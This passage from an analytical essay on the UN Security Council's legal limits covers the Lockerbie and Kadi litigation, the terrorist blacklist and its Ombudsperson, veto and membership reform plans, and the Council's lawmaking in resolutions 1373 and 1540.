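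Libya got further in 1998, when the International Court of Justice held that it had jurisdiction and that Libya's claims were admissible (*Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*, 1998). Libya had sued before the Council imposed any binding duty, so the later resolutions could not block the case at the outset. Tony Lloyd, a British minister, told Parliament that the Court had found itself unable to settle the resolutions' effect as a preliminary issue (Hansard, 1998). The Court's president, Schwebel, dissented and found its reasoning on admissibility unpersuasive (*Dissenting opinion of President Schwebel*, 1998). A full hearing would have forced the judges to decide whether the Council can override a treaty right by calling its exercise a threat to the peace. The parties settled in 2003 and withdrew the case, so the Court has never decided that question.

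### Al-Jedda and Al-Dulimi

The European Court of Human Rights cannot judge the Council either, but it can judge European states that carry out the Council's decisions. British forces in Iraq held Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, for more than three years without charge. The British government argued that resolution 1546 of 2004, which authorised the multinational force in Iraq to use internment, created a duty that prevailed over the European Convention on Human Rights under Article 103 of the UN Charter. The English courts accepted this argument.

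In 2011 the Strasbourg court disagreed. It presumed that the Council does not intend to make states violate fundamental rights unless it says so in clear and explicit language. Resolution 1546 permitted internment but did not require it, so the court found no conflict between the Charter and the Convention. Article 103 therefore did not apply, and Britain had violated Al-Jedda's right to liberty. Orakhelashvili had argued for much the same presumption four years earlier, citing decisions of the international criminal tribunals.

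That reasoning was easy to apply in that case because the Council had only given permission to act. Al-Dulimi, decided in 2016, concerned an order. Resolution 1483 of 2003 required states to freeze the assets of listed members of Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them immediately to a development fund for Iraq. The list included Khalaf Al-Dulimi, allegedly the head of finance for the Iraqi secret services. Swiss courts confirmed that he was listed but refused to review whether he should have been. The Strasbourg court held by fifteen votes to two that Switzerland had denied him a fair hearing. It reasoned that, because the resolution did not expressly exclude review by courts, the Swiss judges should at least have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary.

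The Council's instructions left states no discretion, so it is hard to believe that it meant judges to check the names first. The method protects individuals without declaring any resolution unlawful, but the Council can defeat it by writing more explicit resolutions. The court did not say what would happen then. It did say that the right of access to a court is not yet jus cogens, which counts against Orakhelashvili's broad list. The EU's courts were more confrontational in the Kadi case, which concerned the blacklisting of terrorist suspects.

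### May a state refuse to obey?

No court can hear every challenge to a resolution, so governments may have to decide for themselves whether it binds them. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". The phrase could describe how members must carry decisions out, or it could mean that only decisions consistent with the Charter bind them. The International Court of Justice leaned towards the second reading in the Namibia opinion. It said that members must comply when the Council adopts a decision "in accordance with the Charter", but not who decides whether the Council has done so.

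Orakhelashvili thinks each state may decide whether the Council has exceeded its powers. He argues that the Council's power is delegated and therefore limited, and that without regular judicial review, states' refusal to comply is the only regular remedy when the Council exceeds it. He replies to the objection that refusals would wreck collective security by arguing that the system rests on the Charter, so defending it cannot mean obeying decisions that violate the Charter. He adds that states have refused in practice and the system has survived.

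Wood and Sthoeger reject a right of states to refuse Council decisions they consider unlawful. They think the Council is very unlikely to exceed its powers, in which case such a right would almost never apply. But the case against refusal does not depend on that view. Sanctions work only if other countries apply them, and both the target and its trading partners have an interest in finding them unlawful. If each government could decide for itself whether a binding decision was lawful, the decision would be little more than a recommendation.

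Orakhelashvili's main example of refusal is Africa's response to the Libya sanctions. At a summit in June 1998, the Organization of African Unity (OAU), which had more than fifty members, announced in *The Crisis Between the Great Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (1998) that it would stop complying with the two sanctions resolutions. The general refusal was conditional, though Orakhelashvili presents it as outright. It would begin in September only if Britain and the United States had not agreed by July to a trial in a neutral country. The immediate refusal covered only religious obligations, humanitarian emergencies and the OAU's own official business.

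The OAU's legal grounds were also weaker than the ones Orakhelashvili has in mind. It cited Article 27(3), under which a party to a dispute must abstain from voting, and two provisions that encourage peaceful settlement and the use of the International Court, but it did not mention jus cogens. Libya had made the complaint about voting from the start, according to Green Left's *Libya replies to Security Council*, because the United States, Britain and France had all voted for the resolution they sponsored. Resolution 748 passed with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, so it would have failed without those three. But the duty to abstain does not apply under Chapter VII, which the Council had used for both sanctions resolutions.

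The announcement may have achieved more as pressure than as law. In late August 1998, after the OAU's July deadline, Britain and the United States offered a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999 and the Council suspended the sanctions. The two governments had other reasons to compromise, including years of campaigning by the victims' families, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed. The OAU did not go on to treat the sanctions as void, and its *Decision on the Crisis between the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, adopted the following year, called on the Council to lift them permanently.

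## The case that emergency rule has become permanent

Legal limits do little to constrain the Council if it can set them aside in a crisis and never restore them. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen and the constitutional scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argue that it did roughly this after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On their account, the Council cited the danger of terrorism to take powers it had not used before, then kept much of that power.

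Scheppele focuses mainly on what followed inside states, which she calls an international state of emergency. In *The International Standardization of National Security Law* (2010), she dates the new era to resolution 1373 of September 2001, which required every UN member to change its domestic law to fight terrorism. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law*, she writes that the CIA's secret prisons lasted a few years, while the security law that grew out of the Council's resolutions is "ever more entrenched". She cites an Associated Press count of slightly more than 35,000 terrorism convictions in 66 countries in the decade after the September 11 attacks. Turkey and China accounted for more than half, mainly targeting Kurds and Uighurs with local grievances.

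The count is good evidence that governments turned terrorism law on domestic opponents, but weaker evidence that the Security Council caused this, since Turkey had already been prosecuting Kurdish separatists under a 1991 terrorism law. Ní Aoláin's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), written for the UN Human Rights Council, denies that Security Council resolutions could justify a global emergency, because each state has to show that it faces a grave enough threat. Ní Aoláin accepts that the resolutions have in practice served to "enable, extend and validate" emergencies within states, but she does not treat all counter-terrorism law as emergency law. Rules on terrorist financing, for example, may be ordinary law in a previously unregulated area. If so, some of what Scheppele describes is permanent only in the way that most legislation is.

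### Authority leaps, ratchets and rollbacks

Scholars of international organisations have long written about "mission creep", in which officials widen their tasks so gradually that governments hardly notice. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that crises instead produce an "authority leap", which is sudden and public. The organisation justifies the leap as necessary, and the most powerful member states support or at least tolerate it.

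A leap widens an organisation's discretion in two directions. Horizontally, the organisation takes on work that belongs to another institution, as when an executive body starts to make laws. Vertically, it overrides the rights of the states or individuals who have to obey it. The World Health Organization (WHO) did both during the SARS outbreak of 2003, when its secretariat issued travel warnings for places in China and Canada without asking either government, and without authority from the assembly of member states that normally grants such powers.

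The Security Council is a harder case because Chapter VII already gives it extraordinary powers. Kreuder-Sonnen describes Chapter VII as close to an emergency constitution, and argues that the Council went beyond it after 2001. The permanent members have always maintained that the Charter covered everything they did. His theory can hold even if they are right, because its only tests are whether an institution broke with established practice and claimed necessity. These tests make the theory easier to apply, but what counts as an exception then depends on what one takes as normal. The Council had been stretching its practice since the Rhodesia sanctions of 1966, so a sceptic could see its actions after 2001 as a large step in the same direction.

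After the crisis eases, either the new power becomes a normal part of the organisation's work (a ratchet) or opponents force the organisation to accept limits on it (a rollback). Both have happened at the WHO. Its members wrote many of the SARS powers into its regulations in 2005, but restricted its authority after a backlash over its handling of swine flu. Kreuder-Sonnen expects ratchets to be more common because the states that gain from a new power are usually the strongest, and because vetoes and large-majority rules make decisions hard to reverse.

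He counts the Council's lawmaking as an expansion of power that has not been reversed, and its blacklist of terrorist suspects as a rollback. The blacklist is the better test of whether emergency rule has become permanent, because there the Council gave up some of its power.

### The terrorist blacklist

The list grew out of sanctions on one government, the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan. In resolution 1267 of October 1999, the Council demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden and ordered states to freeze Taliban funds. In December 2000 it extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates, told a sanctions committee to keep a list of them, and limited these measures to twelve months.

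By January 2002 the Taliban had lost power, but in resolution 1390 the Council kept its sanctions list and dropped the connection to Afghanistan. The sanctions now applied to suspects anywhere in the world. The Council promised a review after twelve months, but only to decide whether to continue the measures or improve them. A commentary on Verfassungsblog describes the result as a permanent regime without limits of time or place, with sanctions as severe as criminal punishment.

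Any state could propose a name to the committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. In the early years, the name went on the list unless a member objected within 48 hours. Removing it required all fifteen to agree. Every country had to freeze a listed person's assets and refuse them entry or transit, and nobody could lawfully give them money. Until December 2002 there was no exemption for food and rent. *Which post-Westphalia?* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, 2015) points out that listed people learned that they were on the list but did not see the evidence against them. They had no hearing before or after being listed.

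Youssef Nada, a businessman in his seventies, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave in Switzerland of less than two square kilometres. The UN travel ban barred him from crossing Swiss territory, so for years he could not leave the enclave. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005 without bringing charges, but the Security Council's sanctions committee kept him on its list until 2009. That same year a Canadian federal court heard the case of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen whose listing had helped to strand him in Sudan. The judge compared a listed person's position to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*.

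### Kadi

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, went on the list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his funds by regulation. He could not sue the Council, so he challenged the regulation in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court ruled that it could not review a measure that merely carried out a Council decision, except to check that it respected jus cogens. It found no breach and dismissed the case.

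The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed that ruling in September 2008. It reasoned that the EU rests on the rule of law and that no international agreement can displace the basic principles of its founding treaties, including fundamental rights. EU judges therefore had to review every EU measure in full, even one that copied a Council resolution word for word. The court said it was reviewing only the regulation and was not questioning the resolution's primacy in international law. It accepted that advance warning would let a suspect move his money, but nobody had told Kadi the case against him afterwards either, so he could not defend himself and no court could check the grounds. The court found that the regulation breached his rights to a defence, to judicial review and to property. It annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but delayed the annulment for three months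 so that the EU could repair the fault.

The distinction between the regulation and the resolution was clear in theory but put governments in a difficult position, because Article 103 of the Charter still obliged each EU member to freeze Kadi's money, whatever the EU's judges said. The European Commission tried to satisfy both sides by sending Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, inviting his comments and then listing him again.

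Kadi sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that an authority that freezes someone's assets must be able to support at least one of its reasons with evidence, and that a summary of those reasons is not enough. Judges may look at secret material without showing it to the claimant. If governments withhold it from the judges too, the court must decide using the material it has. In Kadi's case, the court found most of the reasons specific enough for him to answer, but found no evidence for any of them. The UN committee had already removed him from its sanctions list in October 2012.

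In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* by Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), the political theorist Markus Patberg doubts that written emergency rules would restrain the EU in a crisis, because judges hesitate to obstruct governments while the danger lasts. The judges in the Kadi case did rule against the wishes of powerful governments, but the first ruling in Kadi's favour came almost seven years after his assets were frozen.

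### The Ombudsperson

The Council changed its delisting procedure in steps, mostly while lawsuits were under way.

| Year | Change | What a listed person could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Committee guidelines | Ask their own government to take up the case |
| 2006 | Focal Point, a UN office that forwards requests | Apply directly, with no independent assessment |
| 2009 | Ombudsperson, under resolution 1904 | Put their case to an independent official |
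| 2011 | Stronger powers, under resolution 1989 | Expect a favourable recommendation to take effect unless the committee or the Council stops it |

The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, questions the petitioner and reports to the committee on whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the name on the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to delist has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council. Before then, a single member could block a removal without giving reasons. Most of the petitions the office has completed, including Kadi's and Abdelrazik's, have ended in delisting. In the office's first decade, the committee never overrode a recommendation to delist, and no member referred one to the Council.

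A high success rate for removal requests suggests that little evidence supported many of the listings. The rate overstates the problem somewhat, because people with a good case are more likely to apply, and because the Ombudsperson judges whether a listing is justified at the time of the request. A person listed with good reason in 2001 may deserve removal ten years later.

Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl objected that, even after the reform, listed people still have to argue their way off the list, which reverses the presumption of innocence, and that an Ombudsperson is not the independent tribunal that human rights law requires. Governments may also withhold secret material from the Ombudsperson. The post stood empty for almost a year from August 2017.

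### Why the Council gave ground

Kreuder-Sonnen nevertheless calls the outcome a rollback, because opponents won limits on a power that the Council had exercised without any. But the Council kept the power and still lists individuals, with no end date, so his "rollback" means containment. Someone who cares mainly about whether emergency measures end could fairly call the same history a ratchet with safeguards.

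He argues in E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* that the outcome depends on which side can persuade other states and the public that the power is or isn't proportionate. A lasting sense of crisis and evidence that the power works both help those who want to keep it. Opponents do better when the power intrudes on rights that almost everyone accepts. The Council's lawmaking burdened only states, and fear of terrorism was still high when members argued over it in 2004. The blacklist took away individuals' right to defend themselves, and the main fight over it ran from 2006 to 2012, when the fear had receded. He argues that raw power cannot explain the difference, because the United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both.

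Later events offer some support for this. Islamic State's rise in 2014 revived the sense of crisis, and in 2015 the Council extended the list to cover the group. But it kept the Ombudsperson, so the concession outlasted the conditions that produced it.

But persuasion may be only part of the explanation. Kadi had a court that could stop the EU from applying the sanctions, and an asset freeze that the EU did not apply would have been of little use. States that objected to the Council's lawmaking had no comparable court. This explanation fits the two outcomes about as well as Kreuder-Sonnen's does, and two cases from one institution are too few to distinguish between them. In Heupel and colleagues, Monika Heupel raises another objection. She thinks Kreuder-Sonnen's focus on rhetoric neglects what the Council did to make its lawmaking look routine, such as not punishing states that ignored it.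 She also doubts that states have accepted a general power to make law, as opposed to a few particular uses of it.

### The reply from necessity

The best argument for the Council's defenders comes from Kreuder-Sonnen, who allows that emergency action may be an escape from gridlock. The WHO's irregular conduct over SARS helped to stop transmission between people within months. In the autumn of 2001, governments had good reason to freeze money before investigating. The Council later added safeguards in response to criticism. On this view, the blacklist shows emergency power working as it should, with fast action first and review afterwards.

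This justifies the first freeze much better than the decade that followed. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that proportionality can excuse only measures that are truly exceptional, and that a permanent power needs some form of democratic approval. Ní Aoláin's advice on ending emergencies is that powers are less likely to persist when they are made for one specific crisis and overseen by someone outside. Resolution 1390 removed the link to a specific crisis, and outside oversight came eight years later. The Council made its largest concessions after European judges had begun to annul the measures, so it did not simply correct itself.

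The correction also applied to only one list. On 17 June 2011, the day it strengthened the Ombudsperson's powers, the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list. People on that list cannot use the Ombudsperson, and neither can people under the Council's other sanctions, such as those on North Korea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They apply through the Focal Point instead. In 2024 the Council let the Focal Point gather information and question petitioners, but a committee still has to agree before a name comes off. These lists are a problem for both Kreuder-Sonnen's theory and the Council's defenders, because they impose the same kinds of asset freeze and travel ban on individuals, mostly over threats the public fears less, yet their opponents have won much less.

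A listed person who has the support of powerful states can be delisted without going through the Ombudsperson. The committee listed Ahmed al-Sharaa in 2013 as the leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. He broke with al-Qaeda in 2016, overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and became president the next month. On 6 November 2025 the Council removed him and his interior minister from the list in resolution 2799, which the United States had drafted, by fourteen votes with China abstaining. He visited the White House four days later. His break with al-Qaeda was nine years old by then, and the more recent changes were that he governed Syria and that Washington wanted to work with him. The delisting can also be read as a success for sanctions, since their purpose is to change behaviour and he had changed his.

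## The case against the veto and the Council's membership

Al-Sharaa's delisting depended on the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it. More than fifty UN members have never had a seat on the Council. Critics complain that the membership is unrepresentative, that a single permanent member can block a decision, and that the permanent members are accountable to nobody. A reform that addresses one of these complaints can make another worse.

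### Who sits

In 1945 the UN had 51 members and the Council had eleven seats, or one for every 4.6 states. The Council has been enlarged only once, to fifteen seats in 1965. By then decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership, so the larger Council had one seat for about every eight states. The UN now has 193 members, or about thirteen for every seat.

No African or Latin American state has a permanent seat. Africa's 54 states share three elected seats, and the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean share two. The Western states, which number fewer than thirty, have three permanent seats and two elected ones.

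The complaint is old. According to a UN transcript, the Maldives recalled at a negotiating session in June 2026 that it was among the first ten states to ask, in 1979, for reform to go on the General Assembly's agenda. China, which already has a permanent seat and so has little to lose, now makes the complaint too. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said in October 2026 that a single bloc had long dominated the Council and that developed countries had too many seats, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

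More seats for a region do not automatically give its people more of a say. Under Article 24 the Council acts on behalf of all UN members, but governments still disagree about whether a Council member represents itself, its region or everyone, according to a paper by the chairs of the reform negotiations (UN, 2025). If India held a seat and represented only itself, Pakistan would have no reason to feel better represented. The African Union would address this by choosing Africa's candidates itself before the General Assembly votes on them.

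### Who can block, and who can prolong

The veto protects the permanent members' allies as well as the members themselves. Al-Jbori counts at least eight vetoes on drafts about Gaza between October 2023 and July 2026. The Council adopted only four resolutions on the war in that time, and each passed because at least one permanent member abstained instead of vetoing it. The Gaza vetoes provoked anger, as Russian and Chinese vetoes on Syria had in the 2010s.

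A permanent member can also veto the resolution needed to lift a measure that has no end date, which lawyers call the reverse veto. One member can therefore keep a measure in force even though adopting it required the acquiescence of all five. The embargo on Iraq lasted almost thirteen years, despite growing opposition from France, Russia and China in the later years.

When a measure has an end date, any permanent member can end it by vetoing its renewal. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension of the UN's preventive force in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan, and the mission ended. A measure with no end date continues until the Council votes to stop it, so a permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing that decision, which is called a reverse veto. Either way, one state can overrule the other fourteen. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the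 reverse veto deliberately when they arranged for UN sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A resolution could instead let a measure lapse once a certain number of members ask for that, but the permanent members would have to accept this when they adopt it.

The committees that run sanctions normally decide by consensus, so every member has a veto. China used this to delay the listing of Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistan-based militant group, until 2019. In a Council reform debate, India's ambassador, P. Harish, called such blocks a "de facto veto", usually cast without explanation (IANS, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026). Enlarging the Council would let more states block committee decisions, even if no new member received a formal veto.

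### Who answers to nobody

Under the Charter, no legislature can limit the Council and no court can directly overrule it, as the philosopher Joy Gordon points out in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy*. She adds that a state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice must go to the Council if the loser refuses to comply. Nicaragua tried this after winning its case against the United States in 1986, but the United States vetoed the draft resolution calling on it to comply.

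Elected members are only slightly more accountable than permanent members, who never face a vote. They serve for two years, and the Charter bars immediate re-election, so the General Assembly cannot reward a good record with a second consecutive term. Since 2022 the Assembly has held a debate after each veto, which was supposed to make vetoes politically harder to cast. Judging by the number cast since then, Harish thinks it has not.

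Some lawyers argue that the veto already has legal limits. Trahan's *Why the Veto Power Is Not Unlimited* (2022) argues that permanent members, like the Council itself, have only the powers the Charter gives them, and that these do not extend to every veto cast in the face of atrocity crimes. Peters's *Power, Procedures and Periphery* discusses Devika Hovell's related argument that the Council is a trustee for the international community, so a permanent member that vetoes out of self-interest breaches a duty not to exploit its position. However, Article 27 attaches no such condition, and no court has found a veto unlawful. Hovell's argument is also hard to reconcile with the bargain of 1945, because the great powers wanted the veto precisely to protect their interests.

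### The defence of the veto

The veto's defenders say that without it there would have been no UN worth joining. According to Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2015), the great powers made clear in 1945 that they would take part only if they had it. Most other states thought it sensible to require the major powers to agree on enforcement, since those powers' armies would probably do the fighting. They objected much more strongly to a veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes. The League of Nations had shown the risk of great powers staying out or leaving, since the United States never joined and Japan and Germany announced their departure in 1933.

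Defenders also argue that the veto stops the UN from going to war with a great power. The Council came close to that in 1950, when it backed force in Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. By the end of that year, troops under the UN flag were fighting the Chinese army. Without a veto, a majority could have ordered measures against Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments would then have faced a choice between defying the Council and risking war with a nuclear power.

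The record supports a narrow form of the first argument. All five permanent members have stayed in the UN since 1945, including through the Cold War, although nobody can say whether they would have left without the veto. A state with a veto has little reason to leave, but it can stay without supporting the institution and has little reason to help it. Chesterman (2025) sees something new in American hostility to the international order, contrasting George W. Bush's doubts about the UN's relevance in 2003 with Donald Trump telling the General Assembly in 2025 that "your countries are going to hell".

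The second argument is a good one, but it supports a narrower veto than the one the Charter grants. A ceasefire in Gaza would not have put the UN at war with the United States. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that China and Russia vetoed a panel of experts on Iran sanctions in 2026. That panel would not have put the UN at war with either country. A veto only over force and sanctions against the permanent members themselves would fit the argument better. Even that line would be hard to draw, because in Korea the Council authorised force against North Korea, and China then entered the war to defend its neighbour.

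### Competing plans

Governments have been negotiating Council reform in the General Assembly since 2009. By 2025 they had broadly agreed on a Council of 21 to 27 seats, with better representation for Africa and more two-year members. A Council of 25 would restore roughly the 1965 ratio of seats to member states. Governments still disagree over permanent seats and the veto.

| Plan | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Veto |
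|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | Six: one for each of the four and two for Africa | Four or five | New permanent members would not use it until a later review |
| African Union | Two for Africa | Two for Africa | Opposed in principle, but all permanent members should have it while it exists |
| Uniting for Consensus (Italy, Pakistan and ten others) | None | Nine longer-term and three two-year seats | No new vetoes |
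| France and Mexico | Not covered | Not covered | Permanent members would voluntarily suspend it in cases of mass atrocity |

Uniting for Consensus argues that only regular elections make Council members accountable, so new permanent seats would expand the part of the system that most needs fixing. The group includes rivals of the candidates for those seats, such as Pakistan, a rival of India, and Italy, a rival of Germany, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The longer terms in the group's own plan would reduce accountability unless Council members could stand for re-election, which some versions would allow.

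India belongs to the Group of Four, yet its position on the veto has moved close to Africa's. Harish said in October 2026 that as long as the veto exists, every permanent member of a reformed Council must have it, and that permanent seats without it would create a second class of members. The demand for equality among permanent members is reasonable, but meeting it would let more states block the Council.

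The Franco-Mexican plan is the only one of the four that needs no Charter amendment. In June 2026, France said 118 states supported it, according to the UN's *General Assembly* (2026), a transcript of that month's negotiations. But nearly all of those states have no veto to give up, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined. *The Responsibility Not to Veto* (2018), a history of the idea inside the French government, recommends ways to win over the three Western permanent members, which would leave out Russia and China. When France set out the plan in 2013, it also made an exception for a permanent member's vital national interests. A government that wanted to veto could probably claim that exception in most important cases.

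### What eleven vetoes would do

Adding veto holders to make the Council more representative can also make it less able to act. Suppose that each veto holder independently has a 10 percent chance of blocking a contested draft. With the present five holders, the chance of no veto is 59 percent (0.9^5). If the six new permanent members in the Group of Four's plan also had the veto, that chance would fall to 31 percent. Adding only two African vetoes would reduce it to 48 percent.

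A resolution to end a measure can also be vetoed, so giving eleven states the veto would make open-ended sanctions harder to lift as well as harder to impose.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that members cast vetoes independently. China and Russia vetoed the Iran panel together, and if they always voted alike, they would count as one holder and today's figure would rise to 66 percent. New members might also tend to object to the same drafts as existing ones, so adding them would do less damage than the calculation suggests. The chance of a veto also varies by state and by draft. Neither France nor Britain cast one in the 35 years after December 1989, while a draft aimed at a permanent member's own conduct is almost certain to fail. The calculation also leaves out drafts that sponsors soften or never put to a vote because they expect a veto.

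These corrections change the size of the drop but not its direction, because an additional veto holder can never improve the odds of adoption for a given draft. However, states might apply sanctions more willingly if India, Brazil and two African powers had agreed to them, and a Council that acts less often could then achieve more when it does act. Compliance would have to rise a lot to make up for losing almost half of the resolutions that now pass.

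One proposal in the UN paper would ease the conflict by requiring more than one permanent member to vote against a draft to block it. On the same assumptions, if there were eleven veto holders and two had to object, a draft would escape a veto 70 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent under the present system. The proposal would also take away each permanent member's ability to protect itself alone, the part of the veto that the great powers insisted on in 1945.

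### The amendment hurdle

Changing the Council's seats or the Charter's voting rules requires an amendment under Article 108. Two thirds of the UN's 193 members, or 129, must adopt the amendment in the General Assembly, and two thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Council. Any permanent member can therefore block an attempt to limit the veto.

The 1965 enlargement shows that permanent members can come to accept a change they did not at first support. China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, was the only one of the five to vote for it in the General Assembly in December 1963. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five had ratified it by the end of August 1965. However, the amendment added only elected seats and did not change the veto.

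No plan currently has enough support. The Group of Four told the June 2026 session that more than 110 states, well over half the membership, had backed expansion in both the permanent and elected categories, but that is still short of the 129 needed. Uniting for Consensus answered that many states had not given a view, and that those counted disagreed about whether new permanent seats should belong to countries or regions and whether they should carry a veto.

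The permanent members also disagree. France supports permanent seats for all of the Group of Four and two for Africa. According to *Massa veto*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* (Sevryuk and Kostina, 2026), Russia wants seats for Africa and Asia but no more for the West, which makes Germany's candidacy very difficult. In 2024 the Biden administration supported two permanent African seats without a veto, a condition that the African Union rejects.

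In September 2024 UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. In it they promised to reform the Council and to work towards a "consolidated model", a single plan drawn from the competing ones. The chairs of the reform negotiations described its terms as the first agreed parameters for reform since the 1960s. The Pact set no deadline and did not settle the number of permanent seats or the future of the veto. The Uniting for Consensus group denies that the Pact gave the negotiators a formal mandate.

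The talks have produced more detailed proposals since then, but no agreement. In January 2026 the chairs suggested seats fixed to regions as a compromise, but the Group of Four rejected this because it would exclude what most states wanted. The African Union submitted its own model in April. By June there was no consolidated model, and on 28 July the Assembly carried the talks over to its next session, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026). The UN lists a similar decision at each of the seventeen previous sessions.

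States also disagree about how to negotiate. India and its allies want to bargain over a written text, as diplomats do in most other negotiations. Uniting for Consensus, the African Group and the Arab Group want agreement on the main principles first. India objects that this lets a few countries block the talks, since the Assembly, in its 2008 decision to open them, sought "the widest possible political acceptance" and did not require consensus. In October 2026 China opposed both deadlines and a hasty consolidated model. *Izvestia* had reported in September that the first agreements were expected by the end of the year, but China's position makes that seem unlikely. The African Group complained in June that the negotiators kept turning to procedural "quick wins" while leaving permanent seats and the veto largely untouched.

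## Can the Council make law for every state?

The Security Council's fifteen members have used Chapter VII to write rules for every state in the UN. They first did so on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when they unanimously adopted resolution 1373. The meeting lasted from 10:50 to 10:53 p.m., according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The United States had shown the other permanent members a draft only two days earlier. Hinojosa Martínez notes in a 2008 study of the Council's lawmaking that nobody invited or consulted the states outside the Council.

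### Resolution 1373

The Council had usually reserved binding measures for a particular crisis, such as Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. In resolution 1373 it treated "any act of international terrorism" as a threat to international peace, and on that basis told every government what its laws had to contain. States must make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, freeze the assets of people who commit or assist in them, deny those people refuge, and punish terrorism as a serious offence. A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors compliance, and states' first reports were due within 90 days. The resolution has no end date and does not define terrorism.

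Talmon's *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás* (2005), the Hungarian translation of an article on the Council as a world legislature, compares resolution 1373 with the al-Qaeda and Taliban blacklist. Both order states to freeze assets in almost the same words, but the blacklist covers particular groups and their associates, while resolution 1373 covers anyone who commits a terrorist act. Talmon uses "legislation" only for general and abstract duties like those in resolution 1373, which usually have no time limit. Hou's *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator* (2023) proposes a similar test, that a resolution must be binding, general and abstract to count as legislation. She also counts the resolutions that set up the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which is hard to reconcile with the test because each dealt with a single conflict.

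Much of resolution 1373 came from a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism, which only four states had joined when the Council adopted the resolution. Hinojosa Martínez shows that the Council also went beyond the treaty.

| | 1999 convention | Resolution 1373 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | States that join | All UN members |
| Assets | Money used or set aside for terrorist crimes | All assets of people who commit or assist terrorism |
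| Companies | Liable if a manager commits the crime in that role | Frozen if such a person owns or controls them |
| Meaning of terrorism | Offences in earlier treaties, plus attacks meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government | Left open |

The Council only called on states to join the convention, so a government could stay out and still have a duty to apply much of it.

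Costa Rica's delegate remarked that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time. Talmon reports that none of the 37 states that discussed the resolution in January 2002 objected to the Council making law, not even Mexico, which had earlier argued that the Council had no power to create criminal tribunals. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, writes that governments stayed silent because they had no chance to object beforehand and few wanted to do so just after the attacks.

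### Resolution 1540

The objections came with the next large piece of legislation, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The existing treaties on these weapons mainly covered what states may do, and many delegations thought they did too little to keep the weapons from terrorists. In April 2004 the Council's president told reporters that a draft on the subject was a major step towards legislating for the rest of the UN, and that the Council would need to do more of this.

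The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution bars states from helping non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons or their means of delivery, and must control related materials at home, at their borders and in their export trade. A committee of Council members tracks how states carry out the resolution, with help from a group of experts.

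This time the Council held an open debate before the vote, and 36 states outside the Council asked to attend. India, a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, objected to the Council taking on "new and wider powers of legislation" and refused in advance to accept duties from treaties it had not signed. Indonesia and Iran argued that the Charter gave the Council no such authority, and Nepal complained that the Council was making something "tantamount to a treaty by its fiat". A year after the invasion of Iraq, Cuba feared that some power would treat a Chapter VII resolution as permission to use force.

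Pakistan, also nuclear-armed and outside the treaty, questioned the Council's right to prescribe legislation. It also argued that the threat was not imminent and so did not meet the test in Article 39. This second argument was weak because two months earlier the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries, using the kind of private network the draft was meant to stop. Pakistan was an elected member that year and voted for the resolution, which it said was partly because the text left states some flexibility. Algeria and the Philippines also voted in favour but called the measure exceptional. Switzerland, which had no vote, likewise held that such duties belong in treaties unless the need is urgent.

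### The argument over the Charter

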